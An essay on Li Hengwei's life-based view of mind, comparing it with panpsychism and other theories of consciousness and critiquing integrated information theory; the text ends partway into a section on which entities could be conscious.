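# Li Hengwei on panpsychism and the metaphysics of consciousness

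## Li Hengwei's work and the problem of consciousness

Li Hengwei is a professor at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou who works in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. He writes mainly in Chinese, often with coauthors, about consciousness, cognition and the relation between mind and life. English-language journals print his name as Hengwei Li. In his 2023 book, *The Biotic View of Mind and Issues of Posthuman Society*, he argues that mind is a phenomenon of living things.

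That position is part of an old dispute about how conscious experience fits into the natural world. Some philosophers expect a physical account of the brain to eventually explain experience. Others think that mind is something more than matter, and panpsychists hold that experience, or something like it, is present throughout nature, even at its most basic level.

### Career and writings

PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists one Chinese book by Li and six English pieces, dated from 2007 to 2025. The list omits the 2023 book and includes a paper on imaging single protein molecules that is probably by someone else with the same name.

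The earliest book, from 2007, is titled roughly *The Complexity of the "Lifeworld" and Its Models of Cognitive Dynamics*. "Lifeworld" is the philosopher Edmund Husserl's term for the world as people live in it, before any science describes it. The book came out of Zhejiang University's research centre for language and cognition, which suggests that Li approached the mind through cognitive science first and metaphysics later.

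"Representation and development of cognition", an English article Li wrote with Huaxin Huang and others in the same year, fits that picture. It addresses a dispute between symbolists and dynamical systems theorists. Symbolists think of cognition as the manipulation of inner symbols that stand for things. Dynamical systems theorists describe it as continuous change in a system that includes brain, body and surroundings, and many of them doubt that inner representations play a large part in cognition. According to the abstract, cognition develops through three levels: sensorimotor activity, then mental imagery, then language. Li and his coauthors hold that representation is necessary but not sufficient for cognition. The abstract covers what a mind can do, but not why doing it should feel like anything.

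Two other papers are less closely related to the subject. In 2011 Li and Cihua Xu asked whether one cognitive mechanism underlies both metaphor and abduction, which is reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. In 2012 Li and Hengxi Li discussed Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order volition, which is a person's wish for a particular desire to move them to act. They argued that conflicts of desire occur between second-order volitions, not between first-order desires.

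Li published two short pieces with Dong Da in 2017. One is a review of *Neuro-philosophy and the Healthy Mind*, by the psychiatrist and philosopher Georg Northoff, which they praise for investigating how brain and environment relate. In the other, a commentary, they advise constructivists to be careful with formal ontology, the logic of notions such as part, connection and location. Constructivists hold that knowers build their world partly through their own activity.

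The 2023 book is the main statement of Li's position. China Social Sciences Press, which also published the 2007 book, released it in Beijing. After an introduction, four chapters set out the biotic view using three bodies of theory: autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a system continually produces its own components and boundary; pragmatism; and predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when a prediction fails. Four more chapters discuss artificial intelligence, cyborgs and posthuman society. The ninth is about the "two cultures" in cognitive science, borrowing C. P. Snow's phrase for the sciences and the humanities. Panpsychism is not the stated theme of any of the book's three parts, so Li's view of it can't be determined from the table of contents.

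English readers can learn about the book from *Posthuman Views of Mind in Life*, a review by Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) that places the biotic view at the strong end of what philosophers call life-mind continuity. On the strong thesis, being alive is both necessary and sufficient for having a mind; on the weak one, it is only necessary. The label is the reviewers', and Li may not accept everything that follows from it. They call his perspective "groundbreaking", and one of the four, Da Dong, appears to be the Dong Da who wrote with Li in 2017. That connection would help them understand Li's view but make them less independent as critics.

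Their label also raises a puzzle about the earlier work. A bacterium is alive, so on the strong thesis it has a mind of some sort. If having a mind involves cognition, and cognition requires representation, as Li and his coauthors held in 2007, then the bacterium must represent something. Li may think it does, in some minimal sensorimotor way, or he may have dropped the requirement, or he may use "mind" more broadly than "cognition". The 2007 abstract is compatible with any of these.

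"Unveiling the mysterious veil of consciousness: an evolutionary perspective", written with Jing Zhang and published in *Philosophical Psychology* in 2025, is Li's most recent piece on PhilPeople and the one most directly about consciousness. Li and Zhang open by describing consciousness as the most familiar and unquestionable reality in human life, yet seemingly the strangest thing on the planet. If they mean "unquestionable" seriously, they are unlikely to solve the problem by denying that experience exists, though this is an inference from one sentence. The piece is five pages long, like the Northoff review in the same journal, and may well be a book review too, in which case some of its claims could be another author's.

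### The hard problem

The strangeness that Li and Zhang point to is usually called the hard problem, the question of why subjective experience accompanies any physical process at all. Subjective experience is also called phenomenal consciousness, and a state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it. David Chalmers named the hard problem in 1995, although the problem itself is much older.

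When somebody looks at a ripe tomato, light reaches the retina, where three types of cone cell respond to it to different degrees. Other cells compare the responses, and areas of the visual cortex use the comparison to pick the tomato out from the leaves around it. The person reaches for it, says "red", and remembers the colour the next day. If neuroscientists completed this account down to the last synapse, they would have explained how the brain tells red from green and uses the result to control reaching and speech, but not yet why seeing red feels like anything.

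Chalmers tries to show why science will not eventually explain consciousness in the way it has explained other things it once could not. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* reconstructs his argument, an ordinary reductive explanation has two premises. The first analyzes what a word means and defines the thing by its job, as when "gene" is defined as the unit of hereditary transmission. The second is the discovery that something does that job, in this case regions of DNA. It follows that genes are regions of DNA, and nobody who has understood both premises can sensibly ask why the DNA is a gene.

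Chalmers doubts the first premise in the case of the experience of red, because no description of what the experience does seems to capture what it is. His best-known argument uses the zombie, a creature that is physically identical to a human being, and so behaves identically, but has no experience. People can conceive of zombies without contradiction, which they could not do if "experience" simply meant "the state that does such and such". The argument does not require zombies to be possible in the actual world. The inverted spectrum argument is similar. It seems conceivable that two people sort fruit and use colour words in the same way, though one of them, when looking at the tomato, has the experience that the other has of green.

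Other philosophers give different arguments for the difficulty. Joseph Levine holds that a good explanation should let us deduce the thing explained. We can deduce that there was lightning from the fact that lightning is an electrical discharge and the fact that the conditions for a large enough discharge were present. But no list of facts about the brain, however long, seems to let us deduce that there was an experience of red. Levine calls this the explanatory gap. Thomas Nagel thinks the difficulty lies in point of view. A bat finds its way by echolocation, and a human being could not learn what that is like for the bat even from a complete objective account of its brain.

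Philosophers disagree about how much follows from all this. Chalmers concludes that we must either deny that consciousness exists or accept it as an unreduced feature of the world, on a par with gravity and electromagnetism. However, our inability to explain consciousness physically does not obviously mean that it isn't physical, and Nagel's argument allows that consciousness could be physical in some way that nobody yet understands.

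Many philosophers also reject the premise that experience has no functional analysis. On the global workspace theory, for example, a state is conscious when its content is available to many of the mind's systems at once, and the theory's defenders say that being conscious is nothing more than that. They add that experience may seem simple and indescribable from the inside without being so. Eliminativists go further and argue that phenomenal consciousness, as Chalmers defines it, is a philosopher's invention. The two sides disagree about how far to trust the impression that something is left over once the functions are explained. Chalmers takes this impression as a datum that any theory has to respect, while his opponents think a theory has to explain it like any other product of the brain.

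### Three views of what is fundamental

Physicalism is the view that everything, including experience, is physical or fixed by the physical. It holds that the fundamental elements are whatever basic physics describes, and that everything else consists of those elements arranged, changing and acting in certain ways. Physicalism is attractive because it gives a single picture of nature, and the hard problem is the main reason to doubt that this picture is complete.

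Dualism is the view that the mental and the physical are two fundamentally different kinds of thing or property, so a dualist does not need to derive the feel of red from facts about neurons. But the dualist has to accept that nature is divided, and faces the awkward question of how the two sides affect each other when a decision moves an arm or a blow to the head stops a thought.

Panpsychism is the view that mind or experience is a fundamental feature found throughout nature. Panpsychists agree with dualists that experience does not reduce to anything else, and with physicalists that nature is unified. This is why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, proponents see the view as a middle way between dualism and physicalism. Panpsychists do not have to explain how experience arises from matter that has none, but they do have to explain how simple experiences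 could combine to form one complex experience or subject, which is known as the combination problem.

The word "panpsychism" covers more than one doctrine. The Italian philosopher Francesco Patrizi coined it in the sixteenth century from the Greek for "all" and "soul". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* defines it loosely as the view that all things have a mind or a mind-like quality, which leaves open whether mind is fundamental. Someone who thought that every object had a trace of mind because of how its parts were arranged would fit this definition and still be a physicalist about where the trace came from.

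Panpsychists also differ over what "all" covers. Some mean every object, every part of every object and every system of objects. Others attribute mind only to certain broad classes of things, and it is doubtful whether they count as panpsychists. This distinction bears directly on Li because living things are one such class. A view on which every living thing has a mind, even a bacterium, would extend mind further than most people do. But it would still exclude stones and electrons, so it would not be panpsychism in the full sense.

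### Matter or life

Physicalists, dualists and panpsychists disagree about what is fundamental. A life-based view answers a slightly different question, which is where in nature mind occurs, and it could in principle be combined with more than one account of what the world is ultimately made of. The philosopher Evan Thompson argues in *Mind in Life* that where there is life there is mind, and that the two share principles of self-organization. He also describes the explanatory gap as one between consciousness and biological life, whereas Levine had described it as one between consciousness and the physical in general. The hope is that experience will be easier to relate to a living body, which has needs and a stake in what happens to it, than to mere matter in motion.

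Chalmers's argument is an obstacle to that hope. He contends that reductive explanation works in principle for life and every other natural phenomenon except consciousness. If he is right, biologists could fully explain how a cell feeds, repairs itself and maintains its boundary, and we could still ask why any of it should be felt. Li's appeal to autopoiesis raises the same question, since self-production seems to be something a system does. A defender of the life-based view can try to show that being alive involves more than performing functions, or that the demand for a further explanation is mistaken.

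Panpsychists avoid the difficulty by holding that experience exists before life begins, but they then have to explain how an animal's experience arises from whatever its particles have. The question for Li, and for anyone comparing his view with panpsychism, is whether experience is basic to matter or begins with life. The answer also affects which things could be conscious, including whether machines could be.

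## Panpsychism and its rivals in Li's writings

Li discusses panpsychism in *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory* (Ruan and Li 2024), an English article he wrote with Zenan Ruan of the Hangzhou Institute of Administration. They criticize integrated information theory, one of the leading scientific theories of consciousness, for its "panpsychist tendency" and suggest that it leaves out life. They do not present philosophers' case for panpsychism or compare panpsychism with physicalism and dualism. We have to start with that case to see how far their criticism reaches.

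### The argument for panpsychism

Physics tells us what things do. An electron's mass is a matter of how strongly it resists acceleration, and its charge is a matter of how it attracts and repels other particles. Bertrand Russell pointed out in the 1920s that this leaves open what an electron is apart from its behaviour. Panpsychists who follow Russell think that experience fills the gap. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

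1. Physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter.
2. No description of structure and behaviour captures experience.
3. Experience does not arise from things that wholly lack it.
4. People have experiences, and they consist of basic physical constituents.
5. So the basic constituents have some form of experience.

The second premise is Chalmers's claim about the hard problem. Together with the first, it implies only that physics leaves experience out. The third premise extends experience to the level of particles, and Galen Strawson defends it by comparing experience with liquidity. A single water molecule isn't liquid, but the way molecules slide past one another explains why water flows. Strawson thinks that no arrangement of parts wholly without experience could explain experience in the same way. He regards his conclusion as a form of physicalism because it makes experience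 part of what matter is.

Most physicalists reject the second premise. A dualist can accept it and reject the third, arguing that special laws of nature produce experience wherever a brain is in the right state. Other philosophers hold that experience is a new feature that appears once matter is organized in a certain way, which might include being alive.

The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because "some form of experience" may mean only proto-experience, a property that gives rise to experience in the right combinations but is not itself experience. Someone who believes in proto-experience does not have to say that there is something it is like to be an electron.

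### The combination problem

Suppose the argument works, and a woman is watching the sun set over the sea. A billion particles in her brain are involved, and each has a very simple experience of its own, perhaps a faint flicker of some unnamed quality. None of the particles sees a sunset, but the woman sees the red sky and the glittering water together in one experience. The panpsychist has to explain how the particles' experiences make up hers.

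William James raised the difficulty in 1890. He observed that if twelve people each think of one word of a sentence, nobody thinks the whole sentence, however close together they stand. Chen Jingkun (2020), in *Physicalist Panpsychism*, describes Philip Goff's more exact version of this objection as the problem of summing subjects. It seems possible for any group of subjects to exist, with all their experiences, without a further subject. If so, the facts about the billion particles do not guarantee that the woman sees anything. The panpsychist, who set out to close the gap between matter and experience, then has to explain how small experiences make up large ones.

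The combination problem includes other difficulties too, and *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, a post on the Brains Blog, jokingly calls it "a combination of problems". Physicists recognize only a few kinds of particle, so it is hard to see where all the colours, smells and pains come from. The woman's view of the sky also seems smooth and continuous, whereas her brain consists of separate cells in an intricate arrangement.

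One reply is that a special relation, phenomenal bonding, joins some subjects to form a further subject. The particles in the woman's brain stand in this relation, and the grains of sand on the beach presumably do not. Goff doubts that we can form a proper concept of this relation, because we never observe it from the inside or the outside. Miller has tried to describe it more clearly, but Chen thinks the attempt fails because the concept may be incoherent and does not explain how large-scale experience arises. This is a serious weakness, because without an independent idea of what bonding is, the reply explains little about how subjects combine.

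Universalist panpsychism is a different reply, which Goff and Luke Roelofs have each worked out. On this view, roughly, conscious things always make up a further conscious thing, however they are arranged, so panpsychists don't have to find a special relation that picks out brains. But the view implies a very large number of subjects, including one that consists of the woman's brain and a particular pebble on the beach.

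Chinese philosophers have recently taken up these replies. Their debate gives context for Li's criticism, though it is not about him. Wang and Lin, in *Universalist Panpsychism, Universalist Physicalism and the New Combination Problem*, argue that the universalist reply runs into a second combination problem even if it escapes the first. They propose a universalist physicalism instead, which they say keeps the advantages of the panpsychist version and avoids both problems. If they are right, the original reply's strength came from its universalism, which a physicalist can also adopt. The physicalist would still have to answer Chalmers on why the resulting whole feels anything.

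Wang and Yang, in *Is the Combination of Micro-Subjects Impossible?*, defend panpsychism against Itay Shani and Heath Williams, who think that combining subjects involves a contradiction. In the sunset case, each particle's private flicker would have to survive as an ingredient of the woman's experience, but also dissolve because the experience is now hers. Wang and Yang answer that the contradiction appears only if we picture subjects combining like chemical elements or positions in space. They trace this picture to James, who thought the smallest subjects were absolutely simple and closed off from one another, without "windows". If subjects can be open to one another, a flicker could perhaps belong to both the particle and the woman. Combination would then be possible, though we still don't know how it happens or why it happens in brains.

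Some panpsychists take the universe as a whole to be the one basic subject and treat the woman as an aspect of it, rather than as something built up from smaller subjects. They then have the reverse problem of explaining how one subject divides into many, most of whom know nothing of each other's experiences.

### Physicalism and the structure of experience

The usual argument for physicalism starts from causal closure, the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The woman's experience makes her reach for her camera. Her movement is a physical event, so it also has a sufficient physical cause. It would be strange if such movements always had two separate causes, so the experience must be physical.

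In *Physical Causal Closure, Russellian Panpsychism and Psychoneural Isomorphism*, Wang Shuaixiang (2026) points out that a panpsychist in Russell's tradition can accept all of this. If experience is the inner nature of the things physics describes, it acts through ordinary physical forces. Physiologists' failure to find an extra mental force therefore doesn't rule out panpsychism.

Wang Shuaixiang nevertheless favours physicalism, because the structure of experience matches the structure of the neural activity that accompanies it. Orange looks more like red than like green, for example, and a physicalist expects the brain's responses to the three colours to show a similar pattern. If the experience is the neural activity, the match needs no further explanation. A panpsychist who starts from particles has more to explain, since nothing about a particle's faint experience suggests that such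 experiences in the brain should match the structure of its neural activity.

This is an inference to the best explanation, and a panpsychist who thinks that physical relations organize the simple experiences could also expect a match. But the panpsychist would need to explain how those experiences combine in order to say which relations matter, so the combination problem weakens panpsychism even where the evidence is compatible with it.

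Others in the Chinese debate disagree about how to proceed. Liu, in *The Ontological Status of Consciousness*, objects that panpsychists fit consciousness into nature only by turning it into something we can't recognize. Liu would return to thinking of consciousness as a subject's representation of the world. Chen Xiaoping, in *Supervenience Dualism and Panpsychism*, defends panpsychism on the grounds that everything is a system, and finds support in an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which probability waves are waves of belief. Few physicists would accept that interpretation, and a panpsychism that depends on it is harder to defend than Russell's.

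### Li's criticism of integrated information theory

Ruan and Li criticize integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. Its supporters start from what they take to be the essential features of any experience, such as being unified and specific. They then ask what a physical system must be like to have those features, and their answer relies on a measure of how far the system is more than its parts.

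To calculate the measure, one treats the system as a set of elements, each either on or off, and works out how probable its present state makes each possible past and future state. One then cuts the connections between two parts of the system and works out the probabilities again. The distance between the two sets of probabilities measures the information lost through the cut. A system can usually be cut in many ways, and the integrated information, written Φ, is the smallest of these losses. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and the system is a collection of separate things.

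If two elements, A and B, copy each other, and A is on while B is off, then at the next step A is certain to be off and B on. If random noise replaces both connections, all four combinations become equally likely. Under the theory's second version, the loss is log₂ 4, or two bits. Ruan and Li note that the early versions could also give a positive Φ to a pair in which A affects B but B has no effect on A. The third version, from 2014, requires influence in both directions, so such a pair no longer counts as one system.

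The calculation does not require the elements to be alive. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: Here, There and Everywhere?*, place the theory in a panpsychist tradition running from the Presocratics to Russell. In *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch finds experience in all animals and perhaps "even in brute matter itself".

Ruan and Li divide integrated information theory (IIT) into two levels. At the first, it measures complexity and tests whether a system forms an irreducible whole, and they call it "an excellent theory" at that level. At the second, its supporters identify the structure of such a whole with an experience, a step Ruan and Li call a "dubious leap". They think the calculation picks out something like an autonomous system, which they compare to Leibniz's monad, an indivisible unit with its own perspective on the universe. In their view,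 IIT wrongly equates a rudimentary property of this sort, which they call proto-mentality, with consciousness, and so leads to the unacceptable prediction that a diode may be conscious.

Ruan and Li put the same point in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. A theory that is too narrow misses some conscious states, while one that is too broad counts unconscious states as conscious. They consider IIT too broad, because high complexity may be necessary for consciousness but isn't sufficient. They suggest replacing the integrated system with an integrated living organization. They also hold that life is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Ruan had already published his own paper on necessary and sufficient mechanisms in 2023, so this part of the framework may be more his than Li's.

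The argument is better at showing that IIT needs more support than at showing that it is false. Ruan and Li rely a good deal on common sense, saying that many people would find a conscious electronic network absurd and that we know the effects of consciousness only from living things. The first point will not persuade someone who has an argument that such a network is conscious. The second is what we would expect if life were necessary for consciousness, but also if the only conscious systems we had met so far happened to be alive. Ruan and Li partly concede this by allowing that the missing element could be some more specific mechanism than "the also vague concept of life".

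Their charge of panpsychism is also open to dispute. According to IIT, neither a system in which influence runs only one way nor a mere heap of parts has experience as a whole, so Tononi and Koch deny that everything is conscious. Their proposed answer to the combination problem is that where systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is a subject. If that is a large part of the woman's brain, then it sees the sunset and its particles experience nothing, which leaves no small experiences to combine. Ruan and Li say that the combination problem forces IIT to improve its measure, but they don't explain why this answer fails. Wang and Hao, in *Testing, Challenging, and Developing*, conclude that accusing IIT of panpsychism is not entirely justified, and they agree with Ruan and Li that critics should not dismiss the theory as pseudoscience.

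### Which premise Li rejects

Even if the criticism of IIT succeeds, Russellian panpsychists can ignore most of it, because their view does not depend on Φ. Readers have to infer part of Li's likely response to them from the article.

Li would probably reject the third premise, that experience does not arise from things that wholly lack it. Ruan and Li think that consciousness appeared only when life had evolved to a certain stage, and they describe the organisms before then as "simply life without any inner experience". If they are right, creatures with experience descended from creatures without it, and this did not require particles to have experience.

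Ruan and Li object to confusing proto-mentality with consciousness, but that objection does not rule out proto-mentality itself. They write that the monad has "some primitive subjectivity", although it is not alive and cannot produce consciousness, and they say the same of the systems that IIT picks out. A panpsychist could welcome this, but Ruan and Li also insist that no property of mind is possible without life. The two claims are consistent only if primitive subjectivity is not a property of mind, and "subject" in this passage means little more than a system that holds together and acts from its own causes. They probably intend this, since they present the monad as a description of autonomous agents in general.

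Their view of the second premise is harder to make out. They deny that the structure IIT measures is enough for consciousness, which sounds like Chalmers. But they might think only that it is the wrong structure, and that a fuller description of a living organism would capture experience. They never mention the hard problem in the article. They ask a theory to identify a mechanism that is present in all conscious states and absent from all others, which would show where consciousness occurs but not why. A physicalist could accept such a mechanism, and so could a dualist who believes that laws of nature tie experience to certain living brains.

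## The life-based view of mind as an alternative

Ruan and Li say that consciousness requires life, but their article on integrated information theory does not explain what life contributes. Li gives a fuller answer in *The Biotic View of Mind*. English readers know the book through a review by Liu and colleagues, who describe it as an attempt to understand the mind through life's continuity, well-being, adaptation and evolution. The reviewers are sympathetic, and one of them, Da Dong, has worked with Li. Another, Wei Chen, appears to have done so too, on a 2016 article about how people understand other minds.

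### Kinds of continuity

Liu and colleagues take the strong and weak continuity theses from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The strong thesis implies that an oak tree has a mind, whereas the weak thesis leaves open whether it does. Godfrey-Smith also has a methodological thesis, that understanding the mind requires understanding its role in the whole living system. This thesis is about how to study minds, so it doesn't settle which things have them.

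The reviewers classify Li's view as the strong thesis. However, they report that Li's aim, stated on the book's first page, is to understand mind from the perspective of life, which sounds more like the methodological thesis. Their own statement that mind is essentially a phenomenon of living things requires only the weak thesis. They don't cite a passage where Li explicitly says that every living thing has a mind.

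The labels also vary between papers. In *Examining the Continuity between Life and Mind*, Wiese and Friston (2021) define the weak version as entailing that every living system has a basic mind. Their strong version adds that the concepts sufficient to explain basic minds are also central to understanding minds that represent things. Oest (2024), in *Life-mind continuity*, finds the existing classifications ambiguous and proposes a new one, based partly on which things a theory counts as living and as minded.

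Li's view is probably closest to the one Evan Thompson calls deep continuity, which *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?* (Wheeler, 2011) examines. Li knows this tradition well, having helped translate *The Embodied Mind*, by Francisco Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, into Chinese in 2010. The translation is listed in a note to *Brain, Cognition and Society* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a written conversation in which Li took part.

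### From self-production to prediction

An argument that life brings mind with it needs a definition of life that does not already mention mind. Liu and colleagues take theirs from Thompson's *Mind in Life*, on which a system is autopoietic if it meets three criteria:

1. It has a semipermeable boundary, which lets some things through and keeps others out.
2. A network of reactions inside the boundary produces the boundary.
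3. The network includes reactions that regenerate the system's components.

A bacterium meets all three. Its membrane lets in water and certain nutrients and holds in the cell's proteins and DNA. Enzymes inside the cell make the fatty molecules that form the membrane, and the cell uses nutrients to build new enzymes, including these. The membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart and would eventually fail without them.

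A candle flame resembles a living thing in several ways. It keeps its shape for hours while the matter in it constantly changes. Its heat also supplies it with fuel by melting the wax, which rises up the wick, vaporises and burns. Combustion regenerates the heat and some of the reactive molecules that sustain it. But the flame makes no membrane. Its edge is where the vapour meets enough oxygen to burn, and nothing there controls what enters or leaves. The flame also consumes its wick without making more.

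The life-based view then derives value from self-production. A bacterium that stops producing itself stops existing, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad, and no designer or observer has to decide which. A thermostat also keeps a room's temperature steady, but somebody else chose that temperature, and the thermostat may be no worse off if the room gets cold. Liu and colleagues call the preservation of an organism's self-regulating balance "the highest biological value", and they call the resulting directedness life's intrinsic teleonomy. Thompson, in *Précis of Mind in Life*, takes a similar idea from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who wrote that an organism modifies its surroundings according to internal norms. *Toward Genuine Continuity of Life and Mind* (2005) likewise explains the purposefulness of life and mind by describing both as self-preserving processes.

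Self-preservation can't be the only source of purpose, though. A Pacific salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies, which makes sense as a way of passing on its genes but not of preserving itself. In a reply to commentators on his book, Thompson (2011) mentions autopoiesis versus selfish genes as one of the issues that divided Varela from Daniel Dennett. If purposes come from natural selection, the salmon's behavior is easy to explain. Li includes evolution in his account, so he could accept both sources, but he would then have to accept that the organism's own balance is not always its highest value.

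An organism with needs also has to act on them. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in short runs and changes direction at random between them. As it swims, it compares the current sugar level with the level a few seconds earlier, and it turns less often if the level is rising. It can sense the direction of food only by moving, and what it senses affects how it moves. Liu and colleagues connect this unity of cognition and action with pragmatism, which holds that a representation matters because of what it helps an organism do. That may ease the puzzle about bacteria left by Li's 2007 paper, which made representation necessary for cognition. If a representation can be any inner state that guides useful action, the cell's chemical record of recent sugar levels might qualify, though Li may not want to define representation that broadly.

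Predictive processing adds expectation. In Liu and colleagues' account, an organism has a model of its surroundings, how to respond to them, and what it will sense when it does. When a prediction based on the model fails, the organism must, in Li's words, "alter some aspect of the overall situation or adjust its existing model".

Suppose a woman walking downstairs in the dark expects one more step, but her foot meets the floor. She can't change the stairs, so she revises her model and concludes that she has reached the bottom. If she wakes up cold in the night, she pulls up the blanket, because expecting to be cold would not warm her.

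The second case shows why prediction needs a purpose. Critics of predictive processing have asked why an animal that minimizes prediction errors doesn't stay in a dark, quiet room where nothing surprising happens. The biotic view suggests that the animal leaves because it gets hungry. On this view, prediction serves survival, and an animal cannot get rid of its need for food by revising its expectations.

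But the further the account goes, the less clearly it applies to all living things. Liu and colleagues say that organisms evolved sensorimotor loops gradually, and they introduce predictive processing as a theory of humans or "higher organisms" before they describe life in general as predicting. A bacterium that compares the present with the recent past isn't obviously expecting anything. If mind requires prediction, life may not be sufficient for mind, in which case the strong thesis is false. If self-production is enough, the strong thesis can still be true, but "mind" then covers very little of what we usually mean by it. Liu objects that panpsychism relies on a concept of consciousness we can't recognize, and a similar objection applies to this concept of mind.

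### Comparison with panpsychism

Liu and colleagues name substance dualism as the opponent of the biotic view in their review and do not discuss panpsychism. Ruan and Li criticize panpsychism only in connection with integrated information theory, so a wider comparison between it and the biotic view has to rely mostly on inference.

Panpsychists count experience among the basic features of the world. Life is not basic in that way, since cells consist of ordinary molecules and have not always existed. The biotic view therefore leaves open what the world is ultimately made of. Liu and colleagues call it naturalistic, which suggests physicalism, but they also quote the physicist Paul Davies, who thinks only fundamentally new concepts could bridge the gap between physics and biology. A panpsychist could accept every step from autopoiesis to prediction and add that the molecules in living things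 have some faint experience of their own. Ruan and Li would object, because they allow no property of mind without life, but the definition of autopoiesis does not rule it out.

Li has to explain how experience began in a world that had none, while the panpsychist has to explain how simple experiences combine. It isn't clear that the panpsychist has the easier task. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff distinguishes a form of panpsychism on which a person's experience is nothing over and above the experiences of particles from one on which it is something new. He sets out arguments that the first faces a problem like the physicalist's and the second faces problems like the dualist's.

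Li may also have a combination problem. A human body contains trillions of living cells, and many of them can survive in a dish and keep making their own membranes. If every living thing has a mind, each of these cells seems to have one, and Li would have to explain how the cells' minds relate to the person's. Biologists can study how cells coordinate if a cell's mind consists only in what the cell does, but if cells have experiences, Li's problem is much like the panpsychist's.

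Evidence can bear fairly directly on the biotic view's claims about what minds do. Biologists can test whether a plant or a bacterium learns or anticipates changes. Negative results would make the strong thesis look empty, though a defender could insist that self-maintenance is itself a kind of mind, and then no experiment would count against the thesis.

Evidence about experience is harder to get. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whom Nautilus interviewed in *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), has long argued that feelings such as hunger and pain might be the foundation of consciousness. This is close to Li's view, and researchers can look for evidence of it. For example, damage to the upper brainstem, which helps regulate the body, can cause coma. But this region also keeps the rest of the brain awake, so a coma doesn't show that experience is based on bodily feeling.

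Panpsychists have even less to test, because nobody knows how to check an electron for experience. Wang Shuaixiang argues against them by citing the match between the structure of experience and the structure of neural activity, but this match doesn't help Li much either. It supports a link between experience and what neurons do, and it would support that link equally well if it made no difference whether the neurons were alive.

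### Does the hard problem return?

Chalmers would say that none of the steps from self-production to prediction explains why anything is felt. If he is right, a life-based theory that attributes experience to cells only moves the hard problem from brains to cells. It may even make the problem harder to investigate, because a bacterium can't report what it feels, as people can when something in their brain changes.

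In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, Thompson (2022) considers this problem from within the life-based tradition by examining biopsychism, the view that feeling is a vital activity of all organisms. On the enactive view, which he shares with Varela, living things create values through their own activity and act on them. Thompson thinks there is a plausible case that they also feel those values, but he finds a gap between responding differently to good and bad conditions and experiencing them as pleasant or unpleasant. Self-maintenance explains why acid is bad for a bacterium and why the bacterium swims away, but it does not follow that acid feels bad to it. Thompson has reason to want this step to work, so his admission that it is incomplete carries some weight.

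Liu and colleagues begin their review with Thompson's hope that life-mind continuity will help to close the explanatory gap, but they don't explain how Li closes it. They suggest that the gap arises because substance dualism has led modern science to treat life and mind as separate realms, which conflicts with the unity of mind and body in human existence.

This suggests a reply to the objection. Philosophers first describe the body as a mechanism, leaving out everything mental, and then find that they can't derive experience from it. If they started with a living body, which has needs and a point of view, they would have a smaller gap to close. Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, connects autopoiesis with Varela's neurophenomenology, a research programme that combines careful first-person reports of experience with brain measurements. One idea involved is the lived body, the body as a person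 experiences it from within.

The reply works against anyone who finds the gap obvious only because they picture the body as clockwork, but Chalmers doesn't need that picture. His zombie is physically identical to a human being, so its cells make their own membranes and it will starve without food. It is alive by all three criteria of autopoiesis. If we can conceive of it without experience, the gap does not depend on first separating life from mind.

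A defender could say that a truly living body has a point of view in some richer sense, which the zombie lacks. But then "living" already includes experience, so the appeal to life no longer explains experience. Knowing from the inside what being alive is like doesn't help much either, because we have nervous systems and our own case is a poor guide to organisms without them.

### Mind without experience

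Li can avoid the problem about cells by denying that they feel anything, as he and Ruan do for the earliest organisms in their article. If Li also accepts the strong continuity thesis, he has to distinguish mind from phenomenal consciousness. A bacterium would then have a mind because it regulates itself, senses and acts, but it would feel nothing. This reading makes the book, as its reviewers describe it, consistent with the article, but it is only an inference. Li may have changed his view, or Ruan may have supplied the claim about consciousness.

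The distinction creates a difficulty for the biotic view, because much of what the view describes goes on in people without any experience, as when the body adjusts its blood pressure during sleep. An organism could perhaps maintain itself, act on its needs and correct its predictions without feeling anything. Li would then face the hard problem again at whatever point in evolution experience began, and would need something more than life to explain why it began there.

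The distinction also weakens the argument that consciousness requires life. Even if Li shows that only living things can have minds, he needs the further premise that consciousness requires a mind in his sense to conclude that only living things can be conscious. Most people would probably grant that premise, but a panpsychist who attributes experience to electrons will not, since an electron neither maintains itself nor predicts anything.

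## Where consciousness can occur, from particles to machines

If consciousness requires a mind in Li's sense, neither an electron nor a computer program can be conscious, but a living cell built by chemists might be. Other philosophers set different limits. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, so different materials could realise it, and this allows for conscious machines. Biological naturalists hold that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all living systems are.

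The table shows what these views imply about six cases. The column for the biotic view combines Liu and colleagues' account of Li's book with the article by Ruan and Li, and some of it is inferred.

| Case | Panpsychism | Functionalism | Biological naturalism | Biotic view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | Experience or proto-experience | No experience | No experience | No mind or experience |
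| Bacterium | In its particles; perhaps not in the cell | Probably no experience | Experience possible | A mind, on the strong thesis; probably no experience |
| Insect | In its particles; in the insect if they combine | Depends on what its brain does | Experience possible | A mind; experience left open |
| Human | Experience | Experience | Experience | A mind and experience |
| Computer program | In the hardware's particles; perhaps not in the whole | Experience possible | No experience | No mind or experience |
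| Artificial cell | As for the bacterium | As for the bacterium | Experience possible if it is alive | As for the bacterium, if it produces itself |

### The six cases

Only panpsychists attribute experience to an electron, and some of them mean just proto-experience. An electron isn't alive, and it has no inner organization for a functionalist to examine.

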